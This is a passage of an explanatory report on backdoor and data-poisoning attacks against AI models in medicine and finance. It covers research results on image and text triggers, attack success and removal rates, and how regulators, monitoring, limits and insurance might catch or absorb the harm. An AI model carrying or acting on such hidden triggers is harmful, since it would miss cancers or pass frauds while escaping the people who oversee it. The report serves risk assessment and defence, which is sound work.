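The researchers tested two models on chest X-rays and two on tissue slides, using three datasets for each pair. They used 32 training images for each diagnosis or tissue type and poisoned 5% of them, or one or two per category. The trigger combined noise too faint to see with a small patch in the corner of the image. When the trigger was present, the models chose the attacker's category in 82% to 100% of tests.

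Without the trigger, accuracy was at most three percentage points lower than with a clean prompt in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. In the twelfth, it was 11 points lower. These were research models, and some would be useless in a clinic. On one X-ray collection, even the clean version of one model was right only 35% of the time.

An attacker might not need to know which model a hospital uses. A prompt and trigger made for one X-ray model, MedCLIP, worked almost as well on another, BioMedCLIP, though the attack was much weaker when transferred from BioMedCLIP to MedCLIP. Khan and colleagues also tried to remove the backdoor by training new prompts on clean images and making them differ from the suspect ones. In the best case, this cut the attack's success rate from 99.6% to 5.1%, but in the worst case the rate was still 66.6%. Some of the remaining successes may be ordinary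 mistakes, since an inaccurate model sometimes picks the attacker's category anyway.

To use this backdoor, the attacker has to change the image after the scanner takes it and before the model reads it, which requires access to the hospital's image archive or network. The altered scan still shows the tumour, so a radiologist who examines it properly can correct the model.

Triggers made of words can be easier to deliver. In *SCOUT*, Afane, Satyam and colleagues (2025) designed triggers that read like normal clinical language, so a doctor might type one unknowingly, with no attacker present. One attack pushes a model's diagnosis towards high blood pressure, and another steers its referrals. Defences that look for out-of-place words missed these attacks, so the team built a detector that removes one word at a time and measures the effect on the model's answer. Removing an important symptom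 would also have a large effect, so someone with medical knowledge may have to judge which words should affect the answer that much.

In the BadCLM experiment, researchers trained four language models on MIMIC-III, a public collection of hospital records, to predict which patients would die in hospital. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that a backdoor in such a model could delay emergency treatment by changing the prediction for a chosen patient. A false "low risk" prediction is more dangerous than a false alarm when a doctor is deciding whom to see first.

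### How a hundred missed cancers could go unnoticed

Suppose a model screens for cancer across a whole country, and 10,000 of the people screened each year have it. The model normally finds 90% of them, or 9,000. If a trigger appears on the scans of 100 of the 10,000, the model misses them all. It would otherwise have found about 90 of those 100, so the total falls to about 8,910 and the detection rate to about 89.1%.

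The rate also varies by chance. With $n$ cancers a year, the typical variation (the standard deviation) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{n}}$$

For 10,000 cancers, the typical chance variation is 0.3 percentage points. The fall of 0.9 points is three times as large, and chance alone would produce a fall that big in only about one year in 740. A national cancer register could therefore notice it if it had a reliable long-term rate for comparison. If it could only compare one year with the year before, the typical variation would be about 0.42 points, and the evidence would be much weaker. Even a clear fall would not show the cause, because new scanners or an ageing population could have the same effect.

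A hospital with 100 cancers a year would see about one triggered scan in that time. Its detection rate varies by about three points by chance, so a fall of 0.9 points would be hard to notice. The hospital would need a century to collect as much evidence as the national register collects in a year.

Both would also have to wait, because nobody can count a missed cancer until it is found some other way. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that hospitals would commonly take 6 to 12 months to detect a poisoned model, and sometimes years. They add that American and European privacy laws can make it harder to compare patients across institutions.

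The register has a much better chance of detecting a backdoor if it examines groups of patients as well as the average. If the trigger is a particular type of scanner, the model will miss all 100 cancers scanned on it, when it should find about 90. Chance could not explain that, even if the register had checked thousands of groups. But if the trigger is a faint pattern in the image, the register could not group patients by it, because no register records such patterns.

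### What the device rules require

| Rule | On poisoning | On updates | On monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA cybersecurity guidance, final since February 2026 | Threat modelling, security tests and a list of software components | Plans for fixing security flaws | Plans for finding new flaws after sale |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices, a draft from January 2025 | Names data poisoning and backdoors; recommends data checks and security tests | A description of how the model will change | A plan, which the usual approval route generally does not require |
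| FDA guidance on planned changes, final since August 2025 | Not its main subject | Agreed changes need no new application | Set out in the plan where relevant |
| ISO 14971, the international standard on device risk | Covers security risks, with no specific test for poisoning | The manufacturer reassesses the risks | The manufacturer collects and reviews information after sale |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Information security and protection from unauthorised access; no mention of poisoning | The certifying body assesses significant changes | Continuous surveillance, with reports of serious incidents and significant trends |

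The FDA's guidance documents are not binding, but section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires some cybersecurity measures for devices that can connect to the internet. One is a list of software components, which helps a hospital check whether it uses a product with a known flaw. But a model's name and version in that list do not show whether its weights contain a backdoor.

The FDA's draft on AI-enabled devices comes closest to addressing hidden backdoors. In it, the FDA warns that attackers could embed them during training, and asks manufacturers that start from a pretrained model to explain where they got it and what data it was trained on. A manufacturer that downloaded the model may not know what the training data was. The minimum tests are fuzz testing, which feeds a device malformed data, and penetration testing, in which testers try to break in. Neither is likely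 to find a trigger that looks like normal medical input.

The FDA had not finalised this draft by October 2026, but doing so is one of its main priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The law firm Hogan Lovells has already seen a "dramatic increase" in FDA reviewers' cybersecurity questions about AI devices, including questions about data poisoning and about products that never connect to the internet (*FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*).

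Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can agree with the agency in advance on a plan for future changes. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that the manufacturer then needs no new application for each change the plan covers. This lets the manufacturer correct a faulty model sooner. But each retraining could also introduce poisoned data, and a backdoored model could pass the agreed performance tests.

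ISO 14971 suits backdoors better than aviation's numerical targets do. It defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but when nobody can estimate the probability, the manufacturer lists the possible consequences and judges them by criteria it set beforehand. A manufacturer that cannot practicably reduce an unacceptable risk any further may still go ahead if the medical benefits outweigh the risk. The standard's weakness is that manufacturers write their own criteria, so two companies could reach different conclusions about the same model.

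European law requires an outside assessment of most diagnostic software. It also requires manufacturers to submit trend reports, which are a sensible way to find faults that have only a small effect in each hospital, but somebody first has to recognise the errors and report them. The EU AI Act explicitly mentions poisoning, but its duties for AI in such products do not start until August 2028.

Rules for devices built on general language models are still at an early stage. The FDA says its August paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is neither draft nor final guidance. According to Covington, the agency would hold the manufacturer responsible for evaluating the finished device, while the developer of the underlying model could choose whether to file information about the model. The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before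 sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. That exchange may be reasonable for a model whose accuracy gradually declines, but it is a poor one for a backdoor, because monitoring shows nothing until the trigger appears and may show very little then.

### Whether a clinician's reading stays independent

A radiologist who reads a scan without the model's help gives a second opinion that a backdoor cannot influence. The opinion is less independent if the model's answer is already on the screen. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 45%.

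Suppose a backdoor hides 100 cancers, and a radiologist reading alone would find 85 of them. If the radiologist finds only 45 after first seeing the word "normal", the number of missed cancers rises from 15 to 55. The radiologist is still a valuable check, but a much weaker one than a hospital might assume from their accuracy when reading alone.

For devices that help doctors interpret images, the FDA relies mainly on reader studies, which compare doctors' performance with and without the device. A good result shows that the device helps with the cases in the study, but not how often doctors would catch a wrong answer caused by a backdoor, because the mistakes of a model without a backdoor may be of a different kind or easier to recognise.

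A hospital can protect a radiologist's independence by having the software record the radiologist's opinion before showing the model's result, then investigating any differences. But the model then saves no reading time, which is often the reason for buying it. Abtahi and colleagues suggest also comparing the model with its older versions and with models from other suppliers. A version from before the poisoning would give different results from the current one on exactly the triggered scans. They have not tested this in a hospital or worked out its cost.

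Independent checking is harder with text. A doctor who has just seen a patient can check the draft note from memory, but one who asks for a summary of a 400-page record usually has no time to read it, and so cannot tell whether the summary has left out an allergy. Asking the model to explain itself does not solve the problem, because a backdoored model can give a plausible reason for a bad recommendation. The American exemption for software whose reasoning a clinician can review therefore protects patients only if the clinician checks the facts in the record.

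### The cost of refusing a useful model

Delaying a good model can also kill people. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, breast screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method, and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby whose members include device makers, told the FDA that a framework badly calibrated "in either direction" could keep useful tools from patients (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). The Chamber has an interest in lighter rules, but it is right about delay.

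To compare the two dangers, suppose that a model raises a country's detection rate from 90% to 92%, which means 200 more of the 10,000 cancers found each year. Suppose also that a backdoor, if someone triggered it, would hide 2,000 cancers in a year. The model would have found 1,840 of these. The expected loss equals the benefit when the yearly chance of an attack is

$$\frac{200}{1{,}840}\approx 11\%$$

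At a 1% chance, the expected loss is about 18 cancers a year, far fewer than the 200 the country would miss by refusing the model. This comparison is fairer in medicine than it would be for a factory's neighbours, because the people who bear the risk are largely those who benefit. It is less fair if the attacker can choose the victims, because a backdoor that failed only one ethnic group would harm that group while everybody else benefited.

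The calculation also compares the doubtful model with no model at all, but a hospital can often buy another one. If a model with a well-documented history would find 190 of the extra 200 cancers, refusing the doubtful one would mean missing 10 cancers a year. The expected loss from the backdoor would exceed that if its chance of causing harm were more than about 0.5% a year.

### Which medical uses could accept the risk

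| Use | What a hidden rule could do | When the risk might be acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Second opinion on a scan | Call a cancer normal | If the radiologist gives an opinion first |
| Sorting scans so that nobody reads the "normal" ones | Remove a cancer from the queue | Only with a different model as a second check, and regular human reading of samples |
| Setting a drug dose | Give too much or too little | If separate software limits the dose and a separate sensor raises the alarm |
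| Monitoring a patient | Stay silent during an emergency | If conventional alarms keep working |
| Drafting notes | Insert or omit a fact | If the doctor who saw the patient checks medicines, allergies and diagnoses |
| Summarising long records | Leave out something important | If the original record supplies the critical facts directly |
| Advising patients | Recommend a harmful drug or discourage a visit | For general information, with urgent symptoms sent straight to a person |

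A backdoor is most dangerous when the model decides whether a human looks at a scan at all. Radiologists who reread a random sample of the scans marked "normal" would notice if the model often made mistakes, but they would probably miss a backdoor with a rare trigger. A second model from another developer can check every scan, although it may fail on some of the same ones.

Fixed dosing limits protect better against overdoses than underdoses. An insulin pump capped at a safe maximum dose prevents the worst overdoses, whatever dose the model sets. The pump cannot detect when a patient needs more insulin than the model has set, so a glucose sensor with its own alarm has to detect underdoses.

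Patients who ask a chatbot for advice usually have no clinician checking the answer. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* warns that relying on such advice can lead people to delay care they need. Clinicians also paste patients' details into consumer tools that their hospital has not approved. A hospital cannot assess the risk of a model if it does not know that staff use it, so it should offer them an approved model good enough that they do not need the others.

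## Finance and insurance

Unlike hospitals and armies, banks can put a price on most of the damage a backdoor would do to them. They already budget for fraud, and they can often reverse a disputed card payment or correct a wrong balance. But thieves have an obvious motive to attack a bank's model. Many banks may also rely on the same few models, so one backdoor could cause losses at many banks at once, which might be dangerous even if any one bank could absorb its own loss.

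### What a trigger could gain, and what would catch it

Banks had controls against dishonest staff and faulty software long before they used AI. Limits cap the size of a payment, loan or trade. A second approval stops anyone from releasing money alone. Reconciliation compares the bank's records with those of the other party to a transaction. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Use | What an attacker could gain | Control most likely to catch it | How fast |
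|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud screening | Stolen money passes as a normal payment | Payment limits; the victim's complaint | Limits at once, complaints within days |
| Money-laundering screening | Criminal money moves without a report | Checks at the next bank; a police inquiry | Months or years, if ever |
| Credit decisions | Loans that nobody means to repay | Second approval of large loans; missed payments | Before the money leaves, or one to three months later |
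| Trading | The bank trades at a moment the attacker can predict | Limits on orders and positions | Less than a second for an oversized order |
| Customer service | Control of somebody else's account | A warning sent to the customer's old phone number or address | Minutes to days |
| Coding | A hidden flaw in the payment software | Review before release; daily reconciliation | Before release, or the next day if money is missing |

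*Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026), a study of a model that chooses between fixed answers, illustrates the fraud case. A new account starts several large transfers to people it has never paid before, and the model must decide whether to send them for review. The clean answer is yes, with a score of 0.87. When the letters "cf" come before the same description, the answer the attacker wants is no, with a score of 0.94. The study's tests covered customer-support routing, subscription cancellations and the severity of reported problems, so these scores don't show how often the attack would work at a bank. A thief would also have to get the letters into the model's input, possibly through the reference that a customer types on a payment.

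Payments themselves can also be the trigger. *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks* (2023) describes backdoors in models that read a customer's transactions in order. One to three chosen tokens in the sequence were usually enough to trigger them, and the altered model could resemble the original so closely that the substitution would be hard to detect. A customer might set off such a backdoor with a few ordinary purchases, without access to the bank's systems.

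Limits cap the theft even if the model fails every time:

$$\text{largest loss}=\text{daily limit}\times\text{number of accounts}\times\text{days until detection}$$

If a gang controls 500 accounts that can each send $2,000 a day, and complaints alert the bank after three days, the gang can take at most $3 million. The bank might recover some of it, but instant payments arrive within seconds, and the recipient can move the money on just as quickly.

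Money laundering has no victim who would notice it on a bank statement and complain. The money does move between the accounts in the bank's records, so reconciliation doesn't reveal a problem. A second bank may catch what the first one missed, unless both use the same model. The cost to the bank is mostly legal. In 2024, TD Bank agreed to pay American authorities about $3 billion over failures in its anti-money-laundering controls, though no backdoor was involved.

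The clearest experimental result concerns credit decisions. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of research on AI in finance, describes a 2024 attack by Chen and colleagues on vertical federated learning, in which companies that hold different facts about the same customers train one model together without pooling their data. A lender may know who repaid, while its partner knows what they bought. The attacker was a partner who couldn't see who had repaid and didn't change the repayment records. The backdoor still succeeded more than 90% of the time on two collections of loan data, LendingClub and Zhongyuan, and the model ranked borrowers as well as before.

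The lender would notice fake borrowers only when they stopped paying. If a gang takes out 20 loans of $15,000 a day and the lender needs 90 days to see the pattern, the loss is $27 million. That is nine times the loss in the payments example, although the gang takes less than a third as much each day. A second approval helps if the loan officer checks information the model has not already evaluated, such as tax records obtained directly from the authorities.

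Insurers face a similar problem with false claims. *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT* (2024) studied insurance models built as neural networks and as boosted decision trees, which combine many simple yes-or-no rules. For one set of models, the researchers designed three attack records to add to the training data and kept 20 others to test whether a model had learned a general pattern or only memorised the planted records. A fraudster would need the model to learn the general pattern, because a second claim identical to the first would look suspicious.

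In trading, the attacker has to turn a bad decision by the bank into a profit. An attacker who knew that a model sold a share whenever a certain phrase appeared in the news could bet against the share and publish the phrase. IAPS doubted that criminals would find a similar scheme worthwhile. *Backdoor Attack and Defense for Deep Regression* (2021) covers models that output a number instead of a category and draws on work about pricing derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on another asset. A model that slightly underpriced one unusual contract would be harder to detect than one that sold off shares.

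Where they exist, limits on trading orders act fast enough to stop a very large mistake. In August 2012 the American firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes after a faulty software update reactivated code it had stopped using years earlier. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that the firm's controls on its orders were inadequate. Nobody had planted the code to do harm, but it had stayed on a server until an ordinary signal set it off, much as a backdoor would. Limits are less effective against a trigger that causes many small losses, each within the rules.

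A customer-service agent that can change a phone number or reset a password could let a thief take over a customer's account. Banks can reduce this risk by delaying large payments after such a change and warning the customer through the old contact details. If a coding agent puts a flaw in a bank's software, reconciliation should reveal any money diverted through it, but it can't reveal the theft of customer records, because copying a record doesn't change any balance.

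### One bank's loss and a hundred banks' losses

If a bank has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing $50 million to a backdoor, its expected loss is $50,000 a year. For a bank with $20 billion of capital, a $50 million loss would be 0.25% of that capital, so the expected loss is a fair guide to the cost of the risk. The bank can compare $50,000 with the model's benefits, or pay an insurer perhaps $100,000 a year to take the risk.

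Now let an insurer cover 100 such banks, each with its own model and its own independent chance of a backdoor. The insurer collects $10 million a year in premiums and expects to pay $5 million in claims. With $100 million in reserve, it can pay for two losses in the same year. The chance of three or more is

$$1-\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{100}{k}\,0.001^{k}\,0.999^{100-k}\approx 0.015\%$$

or about one year in 6,600.

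If all 100 banks use the same backdoored model and one trigger affects them all at once, the expected claims are still $5 million a year. But the insurer pays nothing in 999 years out of 1,000 and owes $5 billion in the remaining one. Collecting that much in premiums would take 500 years.

Dividing the banks among five models, with 20 banks each, would reduce the largest loss from any one backdoor to $1 billion, but the chance that at least one of the five causes a loss in a given year would rise to about 0.5%. This is usually a good trade for a financial system, which can survive several medium-sized losses more easily than one enormous loss.

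Bank capital requirements don't account for the shared loss either. The one-in-a-thousand-year standard lets a bank leave uncovered any loss with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 or less, however large. The current Basel rules base the capital a bank must hold for operational losses, such as fraud and system failures, on its income and, in some countries, its own losses over the past ten years. Neither figure shows whether the bank's competitors use the same model.

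Stopping the attack would also be expensive. A bank that screens a million payments a day could switch off its model and fall back on simple rules. If those rules flagged 2% of payments and each took five minutes to check, the bank would need about 208 people working eight-hour days. If a hundred banks had to do this on the same morning, each would need that many people at once. Otherwise, they would have to delay honest customers' payments or let suspicious ones through unchecked.

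### How far banks depend on the same suppliers

A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found AI from outside suppliers in 53% of the systems that matter most to UK financial firms, according to Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*. This figure doesn't show how many firms share a supplier. The Corporate Law Journal's *FPC's April Warning* reports that the three largest cloud companies provide 73% of financial firms' AI infrastructure. This is better evidence that one outage could affect many firms than that one backdoor could, because one cloud company can host many unrelated models.

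The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) provide more direct evidence. The consortium is a group of experts from banks, technology companies and universities that advises the Bank and the FCA. Its members surveyed their own contacts, and the results suggested that firms have few alternatives when choosing models and computing power. The minutes give no figures, and a survey of contacts would be a weak basis for them.

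The consortium also distinguished failures that spread within minutes, such as an outage at a supplier, from errors that build up slowly across many firms. The slow errors may become visible only when somebody compares the firms. A backdoor that let a few extra frauds through at each of 100 banks would cause errors of this slow kind. Like the missed cancers in the screening example, the frauds would be easier to notice in national figures than in one bank's.

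In its *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026), the Bank of England warned that advances in AI were connecting firms more closely through shared technologies and suppliers, and that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control AI agents. The Bank is also concerned that, even without sabotage, trading agents at different institutions might respond to the same information in the same way and make a market fall faster, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). In April the Bank told Parliament that it was using simulations to test for this herding, Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported. An attacker with a trigger in a widely used trading model could start such a fall on purpose, and investigators might mistake it for ordinary herding.

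### What the rules ask of a bank

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, the main American guidance on model risk, in 2011. In April 2026 they and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), sound practice is for independent experts to challenge a bank's models and for the bank to validate each model, generally before first use, and then monitor it. The agencies also want banks to consider anything that could affect several of their models at once, such as shared data.

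This guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not binding, and the agencies will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. A footnote excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a conventional model that gives each payment a fraud score, but not a language-model agent that investigates the same payment. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, also withdrew older guidance on credit-scoring and anti-money-laundering models and said the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

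The OCC partly filled the gap in November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The title is the OCC's new term for AI in general, taken from a presidential order. The OCC suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences grow, regardless of how advanced the technology is. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps draft internal documents. This approach suits backdoors because the damage they can do depends so much on the agent's permissions.

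*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a framework under which a bank may consider whether a decision can be reversed. The bank may also monitor for rare events that could do serious harm, as well as average performance. The framework sets no enforceable standards.

Supervisors are also questioning banks directly. Tolomia (2026), in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*, reported that routine American examinations now cover suppliers and kill switches. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, reported that by October regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese-developed technology and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank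 were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. A tested recovery plan is more useful against a hidden backdoor than a list of suppliers' nationalities, because it helps wherever the backdoor came from.

The EU has gone further by imposing legal duties on suppliers. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025.

- Article 28 makes a firm fully responsible for meeting its obligations even when it uses an outside technology supplier. The firm must keep a register of these contracts and have an exit plan for any supplier that supports a critical or important function.
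- Article 29 requires the firm to assess, before it signs a contract for such a function, whether it would depend on a supplier that is hard to replace.
- Article 30 requires contracts for these functions to give the firm and its regulator rights of access, inspection and audit. The parties can agree on other forms of assurance if an inspection would affect the supplier's other customers.
- Article 31 lets EU authorities designate some suppliers as critical and oversee them directly.

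A right of inspection could let an auditor scan a hosted model's weights, but a large AI supplier would probably offer a certificate instead, and the Act contains no method for finding a backdoor's trigger. The exit plan may be the more useful protection, because a bank that has already tested a second model can abandon the first on suspicion alone.

### Whether a bank can validate a model it cannot see

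A bank can't establish that a hosted model has no backdoor, even if it can establish that the model does its job well. The American agencies consider it important to validate suppliers' products, even though they acknowledge that a supplier may withhold its code, data and methods. Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* quotes an OCC report that lists data poisoning among the problems of advanced AI, along with "validation challenges where industry approaches are evolving".

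The revised guidance divides validation into three parts, and a hosted model complicates each one differently. The first, conceptual soundness, checks whether the design makes sense. A bank that can't see the design may compare the model with others instead, which could expose a backdoor if the comparison includes the trigger. The second, outcomes analysis, compares the model's answers with what later happened. Banks are unusually good at this because they keep years of records showing which payments were fraudulent and which loans went bad. But those records can't reveal a trigger phrase that no attacker has used yet.

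The third part is continuous monitoring, where fraud screening has an advantage over medicine or intelligence work. Victims usually complain when a fraud is missed, and the bank can then search its recent payments for what the missed cases had in common. If 500 fraudulent transfers carried the same odd reference, an analyst could find the trigger within hours and block it with a simple rule, without access to the weights. A thief can therefore use such a backdoor heavily only for a short time. Monitoring has no such advantage in money laundering, where nobody complains, and only a small one in lending, where the evidence arrives months late.

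Hosted models also change. Consortium members noted that the parts of an AI system can change independently, so the combination a bank validated may no longer be in use. If the contract fixes the model's version or requires notice before a change, the bank at least knows when to repeat its tests.

When a bank urgently needs to use a model before its validation is complete, the agencies suggest limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. A bank could apply the same limits or monitoring permanently to a hosted model, since part of the validation will never be complete. For example, it might let the model block suspicious payments on its own, but never let it approve a large payment that ordinary rules have flagged.

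### Whether insurance would pay

Until recently, most insurance policies did not mention AI. Fenwick, a law firm, says cyber policies could still pay for data breaches involving AI, and technology companies' professional liability policies could pay for software errors. Insurers are increasingly addressing AI explicitly, more often to exclude it than to cover it.

The most widely available exclusions come from the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes the broadest, CG 40 47. The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) for advertising injury and its *Exclusion* (2025) for products give the full wording of two narrower forms. All three forms have a January 2026 edition date.

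| Form | Type of policy | Harm it excludes if the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

Insurers choose whether to add the broad form, so a buyer has to check its own policy. The phrase "arising out of" does not distinguish a model's mistake from sabotage, so the exclusion would probably also apply to an injury caused by a backdoor. These forms matter most to companies whose AI could hurt somebody or publish something false, such as a robot maker or an advertising agency. They matter less to a bank that has lost money, because general liability insurance covers other people's claims for these kinds of harm and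 is not meant to replace stolen funds.

People could also disagree about which systems the definition covers. It applies to a system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". A chatbot clearly fits, but it is unclear whether a fraud model that returns only a number is creating a response.

A bank that lost money to a backdoor would look first to its crime and cyber policies. Crime insurance generally requires a dishonest act, while professional liability insurance mainly covers mistakes, so the loss could end up covered by neither. If investigators find that a model approved bad payments whenever a certain phrase appeared, but can't tell whether anyone planted the rule, each insurer has a reason to argue that the other should pay. Cyber policies might also exclude losses from a foreign state's backdoor. Since 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London has required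 its stand-alone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function, and an attack on a hundred banks might qualify.

People in the insurance business expect disputes over AI coverage. Rosanes (2026) reported in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that most insurers' policies still do not mention AI, which could leave claims in doubt. Lucas (2026) reported in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that by November, exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional liability policies, and most customers had not checked their policies. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" and called for a more nuanced approach, as Saini (2026) reported in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty,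 Marsh CEO Says*. Marsh is paid to arrange insurance, so it has an interest in keeping cover available.

Insurers have good reason to be careful, because a fault in one model could leave them owing a hundred customers at once. They could still sell useful cover for a single bank's $50 million loss if they capped their total payout for any one model and charged less to customers with payment limits and a tested replacement. They would need to know which models their customers use, but a bank that buys an AI product from a vendor may not know which model it runs on.
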